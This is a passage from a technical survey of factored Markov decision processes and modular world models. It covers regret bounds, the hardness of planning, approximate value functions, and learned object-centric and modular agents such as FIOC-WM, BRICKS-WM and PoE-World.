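$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\bigl(s_i' \mid s_{\text{pa}(i)},\, a\bigr)$$

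The dependency graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences.

With 20 binary variables, there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 states. An unstructured model needs a probability for every pair of current and next states. The probabilities from each state sum to 1, so only $2^{20}(2^{20}-1)$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, are free for each action. If every variable has three parents, the model needs only the probability that each variable will be 1 for each of the $2^3 = 8$ settings of its parents, or 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities per action.

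Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use the example of an administrator who looks after computers connected in a ring. Each machine's parents are itself and the machine before it. If nobody reboots it, its chance of working at the next step is:

| | Previous machine works | Previous machine has failed |
|---|---|---|
| This machine works | 0.95 | 0.475 |
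| This machine has failed | 0.0475 | 0.0238 |

The administrator earns money for each working machine and can reboot one machine at a time. A rebooted machine always works at the next step.

The product formula assumes that the variables' next values are independent, given the current state and the action. This assumption fails in the office with slippery floors. Suppose the agent steps towards a coffee machine and reaches it with probability 0.8, and that it has coffee afterwards if and only if it got there. A model that predicts position and coffee separately assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to standing at the machine without coffee and the same to having coffee somewhere else, although neither can happen. The designer can fix the model by making the new coffee status depend on the new position, which Guestrin and colleagues' method also allows.

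### How much experience the structure saves

Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, adapted E³, an algorithm that counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Their version instead counts visits to each entry in the variables' probability tables. Each step updates one entry per variable, and that entry applies to every state where the variable's parents have the same values. The agent can therefore predict what will happen in a state it has never visited.

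Once the agent reaches a state where it knows all the relevant entries, it computes two plans. One collects as much reward as possible using only known entries, and the other tries to reach an unknown entry. Kearns and Koller proved that either the first plan is nearly optimal or the second has a reasonable chance of success. The number of steps the agent needs is polynomial in the number of table entries, not the number of states.

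Later work bounded the agent's regret. In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014), the bound for a symmetric problem is roughly

$$m\,\tau\sqrt{J K T}$$

where $m$ is the number of variables, $K$ is the number of values each can take, $\tau$ is the episode length and $T$ is the total number of steps. $J$ takes the place of the number of states. It is the number of possible settings of everything that a single variable depends on, including the action where that matters.

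Two later papers tightened the bound: Tian, Qian and Sra (2020), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020). For binary variables with three parents each and a known reward, the leading terms are the following multiples of $\sqrt{HAT}$, where $H$ is the episode length and $A$ the number of actions:

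| Bound | 20 variables | 40 variables |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Tian and colleagues | 57 | 113 |
| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* | 13 | 18 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the bounds grow, not how much reward an actual agent would lose. The saving also depends on having few parents. With ten binary parents, $J$ is 1,024 times the number of actions. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) proved in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* that regret must grow exponentially with the number of parents, even when the agent knows the graph.

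The same structure helps an agent that must be cautious. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) estimates each variable's probabilities separately. After any number of samples, it returns a policy with a guaranteed minimum performance at a chosen confidence level.

### When the graph is unknown

The two factored bounds in the table assume that the agent knows each variable's parents from the start. Rosenberg and Mansour's algorithm has to find them. If a set contains all of a variable's parents, adding more variables to the set doesn't change the prediction for that variable. In the office, position alone isn't enough to predict whether the agent will have coffee, because knowing whether it already has coffee changes the prediction. The algorithm therefore compares each candidate set with every other and drops the candidate when the predictions differ by more than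 chance would explain.

These comparisons need more data and computation. With 20 binary variables and three parents each, every variable has 1,140 candidate parent sets. Comparing two sets can involve six variables at once, so the agent has to fill tables with 64 settings instead of 8. Rosenberg and Mansour still obtain regret that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and doesn't depend polynomially on the number of states, but their algorithm must be given the variables and a limit on the number of parents.

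The data may also fit several graphs. If the lights in the office are on exactly when people are there, both variables predict equally well whether someone will accept a delivery. The choice between them doesn't matter until a new task requires the agent to switch off the lights.

A designer can also leave out weak dependencies on purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2025 result by Lu and colleagues in which the agent then needs fewer samples, but some error remains however much data it collects. As with any nearly independent parts, this error matters more the further ahead the agent plans.

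### How influence spreads over time

A variable with few parents can still depend on many variables over several steps. Suppose each machine in a chain depends on itself and its left neighbour. To predict machine 5 one step ahead, the agent needs the current states of machines 4 and 5. Two steps ahead, it also needs the state of machine 3, because machine 3 affects machine 4 in the first step and machine 4 affects machine 5 in the second. In general, predicting a machine $k$ steps ahead involves $k+1$ variables, until they include the first machine in the chain.

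The effect can be large. In the ring example, suppose machines 4 and 5 work now and nobody reboots anything. The chance that machine 5 works after two steps is 0.88 if machine 3 works now and 0.67 if it has failed, although the graph has no arrow from machine 3 to machine 5.

A value function adds up rewards over all future steps, so it can depend on every variable even when the reward and the transitions each involve only a few. The agent's choices also link variables to each other. The administrator can reboot only one machine at a time, so whether machine 5 gets a reboot depends on the condition of all the others. For the same reason, even when the reward is a sum of parts, the value of each part can still depend on many variables.

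With discounting, a distant machine may have only a small influence on the value. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of an immediate one. The influence is rarely exactly zero, though, so an exact value function has to include it.

Kearns and Koller used the same graph to study how long the starting state keeps mattering under a fixed policy. Their bound on this time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that all influence one another, directly or indirectly. In two real networks, with ten and eight variables, the largest groups had only three or four variables, but in a ring, every machine belongs to the same group.

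### Why planning can stay hard

The sample bounds largely leave out computing time. Kearns and Koller count each call to a planner as a single step, and Osband and Van Roy also assume that a planner is available. Ordinary value iteration must compute a value for every state in each sweep, or about a million values for 20 binary variables and a trillion for 40.

Deciding whether a factored problem has a plan that succeeds with a given probability is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. If plans are limited to polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is still widely believed to be intractable.

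*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, shows that a factored MDP may have no good policy short enough to store, even if a planner could find one. The construction starts from an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power asks random questions and a prover with unlimited power answers them. The MDP's state is the verifier's memory, with one bit per variable, and each bit's next value depends on only a few others. The agent plays the prover and gets a reward only if the verifier accepts.

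Conversations of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If each of these MDPs had a good policy that fit in a small circuit, small circuits could solve all those problems too, by running the policy against the verifier several times. Complexity theorists generally believe this is impossible. If they are right, some factored MDPs have no compact policy that earns even a modest fraction of the best possible reward, although their dynamics are local and their goal is simple, with a reward that depends on a single bit.

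### Approximate values made of small pieces

The worst case needn't be the typical one. In *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 1999), the value function is approximated by a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_{j} w_j\, h_j(s_{C_j})$$

$C_j$ is the small set of variables that term $j$ uses. For the ring of computers, $h_j$ could be 1 if machine $j$ works and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_j$ would then be the value of that machine working. With 20 machines, the agent has to find about 20 weights instead of a million values.

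Looking one step ahead takes little computation with such a sum. The expected value of $h_j$ at the next step depends only on machine $j$ and the machine before it, so the agent needs to consider only four settings of those two machines. Finding good weights is harder. One method chooses them with a linear program that has a constraint for every combination of state and action. With twenty machines and 21 actions, counting "do nothing", there are about 22 million constraints.

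Guestrin and colleagues replace these constraints with a much smaller set that has exactly the same solutions. The constraints for one action all hold if they hold in the state that comes closest to violating them, and the program can find that state one variable at a time. Suppose each term in the constraint involves two neighbouring machines in a chain. The program finds the worst setting of machine 1 for each setting of machine 2, then the worst setting of machine 2 for each setting of machine 3, and so on. This takes about four small sums per machine instead of a million totals. In a more densely connected graph, the program has to keep track of more variables at once, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with that number.

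The method solved problems with more than $10^{40}$ states, but the solutions are approximate. With one term per machine, for example, the estimated loss from a failure is the same whether or not the neighbouring machines work. Terms for pairs of machines could account for the neighbours, but would take more computation. Guestrin and colleagues leave the choice of terms largely to the designer.

They also give a way to check the result. In another version of their method, the program repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. If it settles on a policy, and $\beta$ is the largest one-step error in that policy's approximate values, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most

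$$\frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 1.8. The program can compute $\beta$ after it finishes, but there is no guarantee beforehand that $\beta$ will be small.

*Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that both learns and plans, without assuming a separate planner. The algorithm requires the value function to be a weighted sum of suitable local terms, which excludes cases like those described by Allender and colleagues.

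### Finding the parts of an undivided model

So far, someone has supplied the variables. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, ask how to divide a world model that comes as a single block. They describe world models as transducers, which turn a sequence of inputs, such as actions, into a sequence of outputs, such as observations and rewards. A transducer has a memory $R$ and is defined by the probabilities

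$$\Pr(Y_t = y,\; R_{t+1} = r' \mid X_t = x,\; R_t = r)$$

where $X_t$ is the input and $Y_t$ the output at time $t$. Factored MDPs and reward machines are both special cases.

Two transducers can be composed by letting one read the other's outputs as well as the original inputs. Their probabilities multiply, and the combined memory state is the pair of their individual states. Boyd and colleagues use an open grid as an example. One transducer tracks the horizontal position and responds only to left and right, and another tracks the vertical position and responds only to up and down. A third reads both positions and outputs the reward, and it can have its own memory if the reward depends on history. On a grid of 12 by 9 cells, the position transducers have 12 and 9 memory states, while a single transducer tracking both positions would have 108.

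This split works because the grid has no inner walls. In the office, whether a step to the right succeeds can depend on the row, and whether a step up succeeds can depend on the column. Neither coordinate can then be predicted without the other.

To reverse the composition, Boyd and colleagues test whether a proposed part could be a transducer. When the memory is visible, they use a quantity called intransducibility:

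$$\sum_{t} I\bigl[\,R_{t+1:\infty},\, Y_{t:\infty}\,;\; Y_{0:t},\, R_{0:t},\, X_{0:t} \;\big|\; X_{t:\infty},\, R_t\,\bigr]$$

$I[A; B \mid C]$ measures how much information $A$ and $B$ give about each other once $C$ is known. The sum is zero exactly when the past does not help to predict what comes next, given the current memory and the future inputs. In the coffee task, suppose the inputs are random moves, the output is the reward, and the proposed memory is the agent's position. The sum is then not zero, because knowing whether the agent has already visited the coffee machine still helps to predict the reward. It becomes zero if the memory also includes the state of the reward machine.

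The algorithm looks for the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that could be a transducer driven by everything else. It also checks that what remains can run without that group. If both tests succeed, it separates the group and repeats the search on the remainder until it finds a part it can't divide, which Boyd and colleagues call prime. Several groups may be equally small, so the result can depend on which one the algorithm takes first.

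The running example is a solar-powered Mars rover. The algorithm first separates out navigation, because the camera image depends only on the rover's position, and then the weather, which the rover can't affect. It keeps the battery and the internal temperature together because the heater drains the battery and the temperature affects the battery's efficiency.

### Splitting a model from its outputs alone

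Often nobody can see the memory. Boyd and colleagues then use acausality, which needs only inputs and outputs:

$$\sum_t I\bigl[\,Y_{0:t}\,;\; X_{t:\infty} \;\big|\; X_{0:t}\,\bigr]$$

Acausality is zero exactly when some transducer could turn $X$ into $Y$. If past outputs help predict future inputs better than past inputs alone do, the proposed direction must be wrong. Suppose a lamp shows the result of each coin toss one step late. Acausality is zero with the coin as input and the lamp as output, because the lamp doesn't help predict later tosses. If the roles are reversed, the latest toss determines what the lamp will show next, which adds one bit of acausality at every step after the first.

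Once the parts are separate, a designer can leave some out, which Boyd and colleagues call coarse-graining. This is safe if the remaining parts keep the same relation between inputs and outputs. On a sunny day, the rover's only task is to reach a location, so its planner needs just the navigation part. At night the rover stands still and must stay warm, so the planner can drop navigation but needs the weather, battery and temperature parts. MuZero's model also keeps only what its task requires, but it can't restore what it has left out. In a factored model, the omitted parts are still available when the goal changes.

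### Networks without feedback

Boyd and colleagues' decomposition applies only to networks without feedback loops. A working agent creates such a loop because its actions depend on what it has observed. If the rover turns on its heater whenever the temperature drops, past temperatures predict future heater commands, so acausality is positive even though the rover's environment is still a transducer. One way to avoid this is to collect data with actions chosen in advance or at random.

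Feedback between parts of the environment is a more serious obstacle. In the ring of computers, every machine eventually influences every other, so no group of machines can be downstream of the rest. The decomposition therefore treats the whole ring as one prime part, however many machines it has. A factored MDP can represent loops over time because its graph records only direct influence over a single step. It therefore describes the same ring with four probabilities per machine for each action.

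The tests also require the joint probabilities of long histories, which quickly become impossible to estimate as the number of variables grows. Boyd and colleagues suggest using shorter histories and statistical tests instead, but they haven't yet tried the method on a trained world model.

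## Learned modular world models

Boyd and colleagues start from a finished world model and look for its parts. The opposite approach fixes the parts before training and lets a network or program learn what goes into each. Researchers usually compare the result with DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2, monolithic agents that compress their observations into one latent state and predict how that state will change.

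### Objects and their interactions

Object-centric models divide the latent state into slots, vectors that are each meant to describe one object. In slot attention, the usual method, the slots compete to account for different regions of the image. Several agents add slots to the Dreamer design. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists OCDreamer, which models interactions between objects with a graph network, and SOLD, which learns directly from pixels how slots change.

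Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, separate what an object does alone from what other objects do to it. Their model, FIOC-WM, gives object $i$ constant properties $c^i$, such as colour or mass, and changing ones $d^i$, such as position and speed. Leaving out random noise, it predicts

$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in N_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j)$$

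where $N_t(i)$ is the set of objects interacting with object $i$ at time $t$. If a robot arm is pushing a kettle and nothing touches the microwave, the kettle's prediction has both terms and the microwave's has only the first. A factored MDP has one fixed dependency graph, whereas here the graph can change at every step.

FIOC-WM takes its input features from a vision network pretrained on large image collections. It learns to reconstruct the current features and to predict the next features and the reward. Additional loss terms keep each object's constant properties the same over time and distinct from those of other objects. The model also learns which pairs of objects interact at each step. A high-level policy then chooses the next interaction, and a low-level policy carries it out. For example, the high-level policy might choose an interaction between the arm and the kettle, then one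 between the kettle and the stove.

Feng and colleagues tested the agent on simulated robot tasks. These are the success rates when the objects had unfamiliar combinations of attributes:

| Task | FIOC-WM | EIT | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes and switches | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| iGibson (household tasks) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Libero (tabletop tasks) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

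On kitchen tasks that required new combinations of skills, FIOC-WM succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 59% for DreamerV3. The evidence on sample efficiency consists of learning curves for iGibson and Libero, where FIOC-WM and EIT both learned faster than the two monolithic agents. EIT represents objects but has no world model, so representing objects may explain more of this speed than modeling their dynamics.

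The policy also matters a great deal. When Feng and colleagues removed the high-level policy, success on familiar Libero tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.58. In a separate test of new combinations, it fell from 0.70 to 0.42, below DreamerV3's 0.58. Letting every object influence every other at all times lowered success less, to 0.63 and 0.52. The split in the world model therefore helps, but it can't by itself explain the lead over DreamerV3.

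### How much good slots contribute

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing a scene more cleanly into object slots leads to better plans. They used PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They saved a slot encoder at several points in its training and built a world model on each version, using the same dynamics network and planner each time. Success on the task rose with a standard measure of how well the slots separate objects (a correlation of 0.96), then levelled off once the slots were good.

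The agent still succeeded 74.7% of the time with a poor encoder, which split objects across slots and mixed them with the background, compared with 84.7% with the good encoder. When the researchers also gave the agent the disc's own position readings and trained it to predict hidden slots from visible ones, its success rate with the poor encoder rose to 85.3%.

Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed colours, sizes and backgrounds that had been constant in training. They compared the slot model with two models that don't represent objects separately. DINO-WM predicts a grid of pretrained image features, and LeWM learns a single vector per image from scratch. The slot model's performance dropped the least, DINO-WM was close behind, and LeWM did far worse. Like DINO-WM, the slot model uses pretrained features, which probably account for most of its robustness. FIOC-WM's results fit this explanation.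 On one measure of image-prediction error, it scored 0.007 on the pushing task, compared with 0.009 for DINO-WM and 0.042 for DreamerV3.

### Reusing a frozen background

Slots divide the description of a scene, but the network that predicts their changes is often still a single block. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, divide the dynamics too, into a module for the agent's body and a module for the background. The only link between them is a short vector $z$, the interface. If $b$ is the state of the body and $g$ that of the background, the model is

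$$p(b', z, g' \mid b, g, a) = p(b' \mid b, a)\; p(z \mid b', a)\; p(g' \mid g, z)$$

The background module receives neither the action nor the body's state. When a robot runs forward, $z$ might encode how far the floor should shift in the camera image, but nothing about the legs. A robot with different legs could then use the same background module if its signals have the same meaning.

Two decoders turn the body and background states into images, and a learned mask combines them. Training penalises errors in the combined image, large masks, and differences between the two modules' predictions and the encoder's estimates from the next observation. Another penalty limits how much information $z$ can carry. Training was unstable without this penalty, and performance on the running tasks dropped when it was too strong. To check the division between body and background, Zhang and colleagues varied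 one entry of $z$ at a time during imagined rollouts. This changed about 16% of the pixels in the background region and 4% of those in the foreground.

For transfer, they froze the core of the background module and trained new body dynamics, a new interface and a new reward predictor. A small adapter could correct the signals to the frozen module. These are some of the returns after 500,000 steps on the new task:

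| New task | Source of background | BRICKS-WM | DreamerV3 from scratch | TD-MPC2 from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | Walker Walk | 746 | 636 | 662 |
| Walker Walk | Walker Run | 940 | 958 | 952 |
| Hopper Hop | Walker Walk | 321 | 281 | 194 |
| Hopper Hop | Walker Run | 97 | 281 | 194 |
| Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | 722 | 821 | 455 |
| Walker Run | Cheetah Run | 318 | 636 | 662 |

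The clearest gain is in the first row, from walking to running. Return averaged over all of training, which reflects sample efficiency, was 508 for BRICKS-WM, 421 for DreamerV3 and 449 for TD-MPC2. From running to walking, the averages were 776, 774 and 741, so reuse made little difference to sample efficiency.

Walking and running, though, use the same body and differ only in the reward, so a monolithic world model could also carry over. The table compares BRICKS-WM with monolithic agents trained from scratch and counts only steps on the new task, which is the weak standard of transfer. The Hopper Hop results also call for caution, because the two backgrounds came from the same walker but led to returns of 321 and 97. The runs varied widely, but the frozen modules may have learned something about the walker's speed along with the floor.

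### Programs combined as experts

A world model can also consist of ordinary code. An earlier system, WorldCoder, uses a language model to write one program for the entire environment, which becomes difficult when there are many rules. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead have a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, called experts. One might contain the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another the rule that pressing left on a platform gives a horizontal speed of −2. The model multiplies their predictions:

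$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

The weight $\theta_i$ sets how strongly expert $i$ influences the prediction. Suppose a player presses left beside a wall, and the possible speeds are −2, 0 and 2. The expert for pressing left assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and has a weight of 1. An expert for walls assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and has a weight of 2. Raising each probability to the power of its expert's weight and multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Dividing by their total gives 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01, so the player will probably stop. The skull expert assigns equal probabilities to all speeds, so it does not affect the result.

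An optimiser fits the experts' weights to make the recorded steps as likely as possible under the product, and the system deletes experts with very low weights. This can remove a wrong rule without rewriting the others. WorldCoder has no such mechanism, and its model of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly.

Each system received a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and then at most 3,000 steps of practice. The demonstration for Montezuma's Revenge never earned any points. The altered games had no demonstration of their own. One was Pong with three balls and three opponents, and the other was a new level of Montezuma's Revenge. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means that the agent got the first key:

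| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PPO, a standard model-free method, needed over a million steps to overtake PoE-World in Pong and never got the key in Montezuma's Revenge. After practising inside PoE-World's model, PPO needed 200,000 real steps instead of a million to beat random play in Pong.

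The scores of 100 make PoE-World look more reliable than it is. The planner succeeded in 5 of 9 separate attempts on the original level and 4 of 9 on the altered one. The model predicted the whole next observation correctly in only 31% of random frames from the original level. Like a factored MDP, it predicts each object's features independently, so it can produce impossible combinations. Learned constraints rule out some of these, and without them the planner succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts on each level.

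The experts also need a list of objects with positions and speeds, not pixels. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### Changing the reward without changing the dynamics

The neurosymbolic world model of Tamassia and colleagues, from August 2026, keeps DreamerV3's undivided dynamics and separates only the goal. An extra network predicts a few symbols $s$, such as the agent's coordinates, from the latent state $\ell$. The reward depends on these symbols alone:

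$$p(r \mid \ell) = \sum_s p(r \mid s)\, p(s \mid \ell)$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the office at (4,4), and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent being in column 4 and 0.8 to it being in row 4. If the model predicts the two coordinates independently, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When the office moves, the designer changes two numbers in $p(r \mid s)$. The symbols can describe only part of the state. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, they contain only the boxes' coordinates, and the latent state holds the rest.

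Tamassia and colleagues trained their model on one goal in each of five environments, then tested it on new goals without any practice in the real environment. Planning inside the learned model succeeded in 75.6% of episodes when the model was given correct symbols throughout training, and in 69.6% when it was given them only in some states. The same planner reached 79.3% with a perfect simulator, so most failures came from the planner's limited search. Success varied widely across tasks. The model solved every Sokoban problem except some of the hardest, but almost none of the longer routes in the largest 3D environment.

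Training a new policy on imagined futures worked better. With full supervision, the agents adapted almost immediately in all five environments. DreamerV3 adapted in only one, even though the researchers relabelled its old experience with the new rewards. But in two of the other four, DreamerV3 had never learned the original task reliably, so its failure there isn't evidence about transfer.

The goal could be changed directly only when the agent had correct symbols. Without them, the network could use any code that predicted the training reward, so a new rule about "column 4" might refer to some other place. Agents without correct symbols had to learn a new reward predictor from relabelled experience, and they adapted in four of the five environments. The direct method doesn't work for goals that depend on something outside the chosen symbols, such as which way the agent is facing.

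### The case for scale

Building structure into a world model requires a guess about how the world divides, and the guess may be wrong. A sufficiently large network trained on enough varied data might instead learn whatever division is useful. Several results above support this argument. When trained from scratch, BRICKS-WM only matched the monolithic agents. PPO eventually did far better than PoE-World in Pong. DINO-WM, which does not represent objects separately, was almost as robust as the slot model because it had good pretrained features, and the obvious way to get better features is to train on more images and video.

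*Beyond Tabula-Rasa* (Karkus, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the strongest results in favor of modularity. A robot has to solve Sokoban puzzles in a 3D maze. It has a camera, touch and motion sensors, and a reading of its own position, but no view from above. One module turns the camera images into a 2D map, another chooses moves on that map, and a third controls the motors. This agent solved 78.7% of the hard puzzles, while the best monolithic agent with the same inputs solved 1.5%. The researchers then replaced the rolling robot with a four-legged one and had to retrain only the motor module. When both robots were given the true map, the four-legged robot had a success rate of 73.7%, compared with 81.8% for the original.

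But the modules had help in training that the monolithic agents lacked, including the correct map as a target and a reward for each completed move. When Karkus and colleagues gave another agent the true map, a view from above and rewards for moving between cells, it solved 77.0% without the three modules. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having the right map. Karkus and colleagues accept that a monolithic network could learn the task with enough capacity, computation and experience, but argue that the amounts needed may be prohibitive.

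None of the tests of FIOC-WM, BRICKS-WM, PoE-World or the neurosymbolic model included a large video model such as Genie, which learned to generate playable scenes from video. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point to DIAMOND, a smaller video-generating model from 2024. Even after almost 100 hours of observations, it could generate scenes of a player walking through a wall or teleporting. Larger models may make fewer such errors. Even if they make none, accurate video alone doesn't give the designer a part to replace when the goal or the robot changes.

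### When modules don't specialise

Drawing boxes around parts of a network doesn't ensure that each part learns a different job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on artificial data for which they knew the correct division. In the simplest version, a label $c$ selects one of $R$ rules, and the answer is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

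Each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The modular network has $R$ modules and returns a weighted sum of their outputs, $\sum_m p_m y_m$. Ideally, it would give all the weight to a different module for each rule.

Modular networks can fall short of this in two ways. In collapse, some modules go almost unused while others handle several rules. If $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the weight, one measure of collapse is

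$$1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

The measure of collapse is 0 if all modules contribute equally and 1 if at least one contributes nothing. Modules can also specialise poorly, with every module contributing a little to every rule. Collapse and specialisation must both be measured, because choosing modules at random causes no collapse but produces no specialisation.

With 2 to 32 rules, networks given the correct assignment of modules to rules did best most often. Modular networks that had to learn the assignment usually beat monolithic ones, though often only slightly, and monolithic networks sometimes did better when there were few rules. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, and the correct assignment helped most when there were many rules. Letting only the label $c$ determine the weights reduced both problems slightly.

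Mittal and colleagues generated new data for every training step, so their results don't show how much modules help when experience is scarce. They also gave each network exactly as many modules as there were rules, which a designer usually can't do.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied the number of connections between two sub-networks, each with its own subtask. The sub-networks specialised clearly only when they had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them, which gave a structural separation score above 0.49 out of a maximum of 0.5. At a score of 0.35, they specialised little or not at all.

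### Keeping feedback separate

Modules that start out separate can also become entangled through the feedback that trains them. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, worked out a test for this. They treat the function that scores each action as a module. If $x$ is the record of an episode, $f$ is the set of functions before the update, and $\delta_t$ is the feedback to the decision at step $t$, they require

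$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0$$

up to a constant. $I$ measures how much knowing some of the feedback would shorten a full description of the rest. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, but a designer can check the algorithm itself. The test fails if two feedback signals depend on a shared intermediate result that the algorithm calculates along the way.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, always fail. The probabilities must add up to 1, so changing one changes the others. Suppose an agent goes left, right or up with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it goes left and gets a return of −1, a basic policy gradient update changes the three actions' scores in proportion to −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. The scores for right and up rise, although the agent tried neither. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because the same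 later rewards count toward the feedback for several decisions.

One-step temporal difference methods, such as Q-learning, can pass because their feedback, the difference between the target and the old Q-value, depends only on one recorded step and the old values. They must meet two conditions. First, no two steps in the episode may lead to the same state, since their targets would share the same estimate of that state's value. Second, the actions' value functions must not share parameters. Tabular Q-learning and Sarsa meet the second condition, but an ordinary deep Q-network does not.

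The experiments used tasks of two or three decisions. After an agent had learned a task, the researchers changed the environment so that one decision had to change and the others were still correct. They compared PPO, a policy gradient method, with the cloned Vickrey society (CVS), a one-step method in which separate networks bid for the right to act. Both learned the original tasks at similar speeds, but CVS adapted faster in all nine transfer tasks. The gap was largest when only the last of three decisions had to change, where CVS was 13.9 times as efficient as PPO. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action was also slower than CVS. In the task with the largest gap, this version first unlearned the two correct decisions and then relearned them.

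The result was different in a test of forgetting, where agents learned one task, then another with different correct actions, and then returned to the first. CVS relearned the first task more than ten times as fast as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well. Separate parameters seem to have prevented forgetting here without independent feedback. Chang and colleagues say they don't yet have a theory of when separate parameters matter more than independent feedback, or the reverse.

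Their criterion applies to a single update. Over many updates, Q-learning still spreads a change in one reward to the values of earlier states. A Q-table can therefore meet the criterion even though its entries aren't modules that a designer could replace separately.

By the same reasoning, a world model that trains all its parts on one prediction error fails the test, because every part's feedback contains that error. In BRICKS-WM, for example, a mistake in the combined image changes both the body and background modules during the original training. Freezing the core of the background module during transfer prevents such mistakes from changing that core.

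### Boundaries in the wrong place

The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that slot models assume the environment divides cleanly into separate objects. Nazirjonov and colleagues fixed the number of slots before training, at four for PushT and three for a task with a robot arm and a cube. The number of slots stays the same even if the number of objects changes, as when a cup breaks or two lumps of dough merge. In the cube task, the encoder put the robot arm and its shadow in one slot. That works while they move together, but moving the lamp would shift the shadow without moving the arm. When the researchers gave the objects in PushT new shapes, every model failed, with or without slots, because shape affects how objects move on contact.

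Modeling dense interactions takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. Ten objects have 90 ordered pairs, and a hundred have 9,900. FIOC-WM assumes that only a few pairs interact at a time, and it adds up their effects. This sum can be wrong when an effect depends on several objects acting together. If a box is so heavy that it moves only when two robots push it together, each robot's separate effect is zero, so adding the effects predicts that the box won't move even when both push.

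In BRICKS-WM, influence runs only from the body to the background. If a robot walks into a wall, the body module has no input that contains the wall. Zhang and colleagues expect the body's state to pick up such effects from new observations, but the agent gets no new observations while it is imagining several steps ahead. They acknowledge that the design may not suit environments where the body and background strongly influence each other.

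Even well-chosen modules can pass on mistakes. In the 3D Sokoban task, the motor module solved 94.3% of hard puzzles when it received correct instructions. The rate fell to 81.8% with the learned planner and a perfect map, and to 78.7% when the learned map replaced the perfect one. The second drop is small, but a wrong map can make the planner push a box against a wall, where it may be stuck permanently. Karkus and colleagues trained the planner on correct maps, so it wasn't trained to handle map errors. They suggest training the modules together afterwards. The planner could then learn to work around the mapper's typical mistakes, but it might do worse if someone later replaced the mapper.

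## What modular agents let people understand

People often say that modular agents are easier to understand. They may mean that a person can read the agent's goal, can explain or predict its actions, or can verify that it has some property, such as rarely breaking decorations. An agent can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### Reading the goal

The reward machine for the coffee task is easy to read because it has only six rules, and they refer to things a person can recognise, such as coffee and the office. The Q-table for the same task has 864 numbers, and no single number represents coffee.

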